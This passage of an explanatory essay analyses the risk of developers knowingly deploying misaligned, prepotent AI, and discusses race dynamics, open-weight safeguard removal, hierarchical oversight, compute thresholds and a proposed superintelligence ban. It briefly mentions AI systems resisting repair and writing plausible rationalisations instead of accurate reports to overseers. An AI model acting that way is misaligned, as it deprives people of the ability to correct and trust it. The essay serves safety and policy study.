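Well-meaning developers could reason in a similar way. Carlsmith suggests that a developer might deploy a system that fails its own safety standards because it expects its competitors' systems to be worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival's system would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that a developer could prevent its launch by deploying a system with a 30% chance of doing so. Deploying first lowers the risk by 20 percentage points if the rival is certain to launch, but raises it by 30 if the rival would have held back. Deploying is the safer choice only if the rival's chance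 of launching is above 60%, since 60% of 50% is 30%. The decision therefore depends heavily on guessing the rival's intentions correctly. The rival may be making the same calculation, and each side's preparations make the other's launch more likely.

Races do not always undermine safety. Carlsmith points out that drug companies also compete to be first, without a general collapse in safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces keep standards up. Those forces are much weaker between armies at war, and they hardly restrain terrorists.

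### Knowing gambles

Carlsmith asks why anyone would deploy a system that will in fact seek power in ways its developers did not intend. The worst outcome Carlsmith considers is humanity permanently losing power, which need not mean extinction, but the analysis also applies to extinction. Carlsmith divides the decision into what the developers believe about the system and what they think they would gain or lose by deploying it. The possible gains include profit, power, prestige, cures for diseases and keeping up with a competitor, and some of these might come before anything went wrong.

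Carlsmith illustrates how strong the temptation could be by imagining that scientists have bred chimpanzees cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees would seize power in some circumstances, but with the right rewards they would also design vaccines and win elections for people. During a pandemic, it would be hard to leave them in the laboratory. Carlsmith therefore expects the main danger to come from systems that are useful and seem to behave well in tests, and does not expect anyone to deploy a misaligned system that is obviously useless. In ARCHES's terms, most of the danger then falls under types 1b and 1c.

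Carlsmith thinks some developers may knowingly accept a "non-trivial (though probably not overwhelming)" risk of their own death. People have risked their lives for glory, ideology and scientific discovery, among other things. A simple model shows how selfishness could make such a gamble seem reasonable. Suppose a developer would gain G from a successful deployment, would lose L by dying, and does not care about anyone else. If the probability of disaster is p, deploying looks worthwhile to them when (1 − p)G > pL, or equivalently when p < G/(G + L). A developer who valued success a tenth as much as their own life would accept any risk below 1/11, or about 9%. Everyone else would face the same risk of death but might get little of the gain.

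People inside AI companies already describe their employers' decisions as gambles. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, even though there is still no reliable way to align their systems. The researcher also said that senior employees were the most worried. In November 2026, Mills reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

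In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. These replies are evidence that the companies take the danger seriously, though neither company committed to slowing down in the future.

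Even if the employees' fears are justified, releasing one of these models would not be type 1e. They think that a release would be dangerous, but nobody in Mills's report claims to know that a model is prepotent, let alone that humanity could not survive it. A developer can accept a danger without recognising that the system is an MPAI, unless "recognise" has a very low threshold. Companies accept lesser risks openly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly after it had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, though only trusted testers would at first be able to use its most powerful cybersecurity abilities.

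Disagreements inside these companies also complicate the classification. Several employees told Mills that executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were. If executives deploy an MPAI without understanding the risk, the deployment is closer to type 1c than to type 1e, even if some employees understand the risk and object. Critch and Krueger suggest that type 1a may be the better description if developers are too poorly coordinated to reach a clear consensus about a system.

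### Motive without means

One objection to worrying about type 1e is that the people most likely to do it are the least able to. The person behind ChaosGPT had only a chatbot to work with. Companies that can train the most powerful models have investors, regulators and thousands of employees who would probably object to deploying a system that could kill them. Carlsmith agrees that responsible developers may tend to have more money and talent, but expects more and more groups to become able to build powerful systems unless somebody prevents it. The spread of capable open-weight models could speed this up. The chance that at least one group is reckless increases with the number of groups.

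Suppose that n groups can each build a misaligned prepotent AI, and that each independently has a 1% chance of knowingly deploying one. The chance that at least one group does so is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 5% for 5 groups and 63% for 100. Once one group has deployed, the restraint of the others would not help.

The 1% is invented, and the real figure could be far lower. The groups' decisions may also not be independent. If a single shared cause decided whether every group deployed, the chance of at least one deployment would stay at 1% however many groups there were. A race could instead raise the chance, since one group's preparations might push others into deploying.

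Some groups would also be more dangerous than others. If 99 groups each had a one in ten thousand chance of deploying such a system and the last had a 10% chance, the chance that at least one would deploy it would be about 11%, almost all of it from the last group. The total number of capable groups would then matter much less than whether that one was among them.

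## Which research directions are proposed against it, and where do they stand?

The general remedy that Critch and Krueger propose for type 1e aims to keep reckless groups from building or obtaining an MPAI, which is the priority if a single such group could account for most of the danger. Better alignment methods would not be enough, because they protect people only if developers use them, and a developer who does not care whether humanity survives may not. Such a developer might even welcome better control, since a system can follow its owner's instructions faithfully, and so count as aligned in the ordinary sense, while carrying out a plan that nobody will survive.

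Alignment research could still help indirectly, although ARCHES does not make this argument. A group that is losing a race might deploy a deadly system only because a safe one would take years longer to build. If safety took no extra time, the group would no longer have that reason to deploy the deadly system.

Critch and Krueger mention type 1e in arguing for Direction 28 (reimplementation security), Direction 17 (human oversight throughout a hierarchy of AI systems) and Direction 15 (relationships between AI systems). Some of their other proposals are relevant to type 1e but don't mention it.

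### Making systems hard to modify

Reimplementation security means preventing people from modifying or rebuilding an AI system in ways that make it unsafe. Critch and Krueger compare the system to an employee who can make large payments from a company's bank account. The company hopes that no outsider could get the employee to misuse that power by slipping them a drug that distorts their judgement. ARCHES suggests three measures:

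- Before sharing a system that someone could turn into a public threat, developers would obfuscate its code, so that people could use the program without easily understanding how it works.
- Engineers working on a near-prepotent system would run experiments and make changes without being able to read all of its source code.
- Access to hardware that could reverse-engineer such a system would be subject to close monitoring, and often to restriction. Supply-chain software that now forecasts demand might help to detect large private computing centres.

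These measures mainly stop people who need someone else's system, because a team that has built its own MPAI already has the code and hardware. Restricting access to source code might stop a lone engineer who believes humanity should end, but not the head of the project. Critch and Krueger also warn that an AI that resisted correction could use the same techniques to keep people from repairing it.

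A developer gives up most of this protection by releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an attempt to build protection into the model itself by removing material related to biological threats from the training data, so that the model would lack the knowledge instead of merely refusing to share it. None of the defences the researchers tested held up against attacks that combined several techniques. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that even modifications made without harmful intent can weaken a model's safeguards, and that evaluators often test only the original version.

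Another approach is to test, before releasing a model, how much harm a modified version could do. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), researchers trained the company's open model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible at biological and hacking tasks. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered. Such a result is reassuring only while open models are well behind closed ones.

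The Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the filtering and 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Refusals had not limited Kimi K3 much either. The Decoder reports that British and American government evaluators found its safeguards did not block offensive hacking tasks.

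Safeguards can also be cheap to remove. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, and puts the cost of removing its safeguards at about $1,200. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly, did so 56 times. None of these models is prepotent, but the results suggest that developers cannot yet publish a dangerous model's weights and rely on safeguards to control how people use it.

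Keeping the weights secret delays wider access to a model's capabilities, though perhaps not for long. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each major open-weight model became available with the date a public closed model first matched its score on a combined index of benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release on November 4, 2026. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on December 1.

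Other methods give different gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average at four months for early 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Private tests may be more reliable because developers cannot train on their questions. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores sooner with unreleased models, in which case the true gap is longer. If the pattern held up to near-prepotent systems, the first developers to build one would have a few months to a year before many other groups could do the same.

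### Holding people responsible

Direction 17 aims to keep people involved in the decisions of large groups of AI systems. The systems would form a hierarchy, and a system that was unsure what to do would query the level above. People would answer questions at most or all levels, not only at the top. Critch and Krueger compare this to the rule that California charities with revenue of $2 million or more must hire independent auditors, which spares the state from auditing them all.

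The benefit for type 1e is that laws could target individuals. Critch and Krueger suggest that national or worldwide laws could punish people in the hierarchy who neglected their safety duties. A leader who wanted to deploy an MPAI would then depend on many subordinates with a personal reason to refuse. But punishment after deployment would not deter someone who expects everyone to die, so such a law would have to penalise the preparations and be enforced before deployment.

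In Direction 16, AI systems would act as middle managers, summarising the work of the systems below them in reports that human overseers could understand. Critch and Krueger think this could reduce Tier 1 risks "in full generality", but the specific risks they discuss are types 1a to 1d. Developers who knowingly deploy an MPAI do not need reports to learn what it will do, but accurate reports would help against type 1e if they reached outsiders who could intervene. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that a system might produce plausible rationalisations instead of describing what it had done.

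Hierarchies can supervise a very large number of systems with few people, which is both their appeal and their weakness. If every supervisor oversees ten subordinates, a hierarchy with six levels below the top has a million systems in its bottom row. One person at the top would read only ten reports, but putting a person in every supervisory position would take 111,111 people. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from ARCHES.) Critch and Krueger warn that institutions might leave people out to work faster or to avoid accountability, in which case the research would mostly make AI more capable. The people who remained might not care about unprecedented disasters, or might feel uncomfortable raising them.

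A group planning a type 1e deployment would have the strongest reason to leave people out, so voluntary oversight is unlikely to restrain it. Existing proposals are largely voluntary. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes reporting how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

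### Intervening before it is too late

Direction 15 is a way to detect dangerous relationships between AI systems, such as a war that one team knows will become unsurvivable. Critch and Krueger suggest that "peacekeeping" AI systems could notice the conflict and enforce peace, but they do not explain how. A peacekeeper strong enough to restrain several near-prepotent systems might also be dangerous, a difficulty they don't discuss here.

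If the research failed because relationships between powerful AI systems proved too complicated to make safe, researchers could still advise governments to allow at most one such system, or none. As a starting point, Critch and Krueger suggest observing how AI systems behave in simple games that reward both cooperation and betrayal. They caution that this approach, which they call "build first, understand later", becomes less safe as the systems become more capable. Direction 15 also offers little protection against a lone group that deploys an MPAI without any conflict.

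ARCHES has a broader objective, existential safety systems, that would cover deployment by a lone group. Such a system is an organisation of people, automated tools or both that exists mainly to protect humanity from threats to its survival. It might monitor manufacturing around the world, forecast dangerous inventions, warn of conflicts or order powerful AI systems to shut down. Critch and Krueger think some government agencies may already qualify. A shutdown order would have to come before an AI system was both in use and prepotent, since by definition nobody could stop it afterwards.

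An organisation with such powers could do great harm if someone misused them. Critch and Krueger therefore expect strong pressure for many countries to share control of it, and they worry that disagreement over the terms could prevent its creation.

Sharing control also underlies the ARCHES objective of reducing idiosyncratic risk-taking. Two groups might each be willing to risk extinction for a political goal the other does not share. If both oversee the same system, each has a reason to stop the other from taking that risk. One way to share oversight is to let any member of a diverse committee start a shutdown.

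Suppose each of a committee's three members has an independent 90% chance of stopping a reckless deployment. The chance that at least one stops it is 99.9%. But if each also has a 5% chance of stopping a harmless deployment by mistake, the committee will block about 14% of harmless deployments. Critch and Krueger recognise this drawback, and note that frequent shutdowns could make a system not worth sharing. They add that involving more groups can make coordination harder and leave nobody feeling responsible. The arrangement also requires developers to accept partners, which a terrorist organisation would not do.

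### Setting a threshold

An outside body can oversee dangerous projects only if it knows which ones to look at. Direction 26 would establish what a group needs in order to build a prepotent AI, such as a certain amount of computing power or data. Groups above the threshold would have to register and accept audits, much as American farms become subject to extra rules when they reach a certain size. Critch and Krueger want society to agree on the boundaries between four kinds of computing activity:

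1. those that are obviously safe;
2. those that require developers to take their own precautions;
3. those that require oversight by a third party;
4. those that nobody may carry out under any conditions.

Their example of the fourth kind is developing an MPAI. Direction 26 does not mention type 1e, but it would forbid that project before anyone had to decide whether a deployment was voluntary or whether internal use counted as deployment.

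Finding the right threshold without building a prepotent AI is difficult. Critch and Krueger propose measuring how extra speed and memory help AI systems win games against people or other programs, and eventually developing a theory that predicts which competitor will dominate. They acknowledge that the experiments might produce systems with a general tendency to dominate. Malicious groups could also learn from published results what to acquire. Developers might obtain slightly less computing power than would trigger an audit, just as drivers tend to travel close to the speed limit.

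Developers might also fall below a threshold because their methods improve. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model partly by whether its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had used less than this for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under the law if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but a company that kept every model below it would not be, however capable its models were.

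A fixed threshold becomes less protective as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a system that once took 10^26 operations to train would take about 4 × 10^24 after three years. This is also a problem for international agreements. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for Plan A, a proposal that would allow developers to publish better training methods because monitors would watch every computing centre large enough to exploit them. One commenter points out that the disclosure covers only *most* of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have used more.

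Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. Loss tracks a model's ability more directly than computing power does, but it does not capture what the model learns in later training. Kaplan, who was responding to this proposal, considers loss an excellent research tool that has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

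Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log all their computing work and disclose what share of it goes into making AI more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They argue that a basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. Both proposals assume that the authorities know which companies to check, so neither would do much about a secret project.

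### Disclosure laws and bans

SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but the law does not forbid them from deploying a dangerous model. Disclosure might warn the authorities before a type 1e deployment, if the developer were honest.

The most direct legislative proposal is Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill from September 2026. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new federal agency would monitor advanced systems throughout their development and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing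 nuclear weapons.

The bill would avoid many of the difficulties in defining type 1e, because its ban depends on what a system can do rather than on what its developers believe. It would also cover systems that can "easily be modified" to reach human level, which could matter for open-weight models. However, its definition does not exactly match prepotence, and might not cover a system that was prepotent only because it copied itself too fast.

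In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress and that President Trump had resisted calls for greater oversight of AI.

One objection to any such ban is that responsible developers would obey it while reckless groups and rival countries carried on. Supporters can reply that a ban would still obstruct a reckless group, because the group would find it harder to hire engineers, raise money and buy chips, and the police could intervene before it deployed anything. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls. The strength of this reply depends on the resources needed to build an MPAI. Authorities can watch for a project that needs thousands of people and a huge computing centre, but they could easily miss a small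 team using ordinary rented hardware.

Nonproliferation, or preventing dangerous AI from spreading to more groups, raises a different objection. It would leave a few companies and governments in control of the most powerful systems, and everyone else would have to trust them. Vonk, who often argues for open models, points out that nobody can take away, reprice or quietly change a model that runs on your own computer. Critch and Krueger also warn that institutions working together on oversight might collude to gain power over everyone else.

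One reply is that a government could leave ordinary open-weight models alone and restrict only those that approach prepotence, since Critch and Krueger say that the effort developers put into security should be in proportion to the risk. The government would have to identify the models to restrict before anyone published their weights, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.
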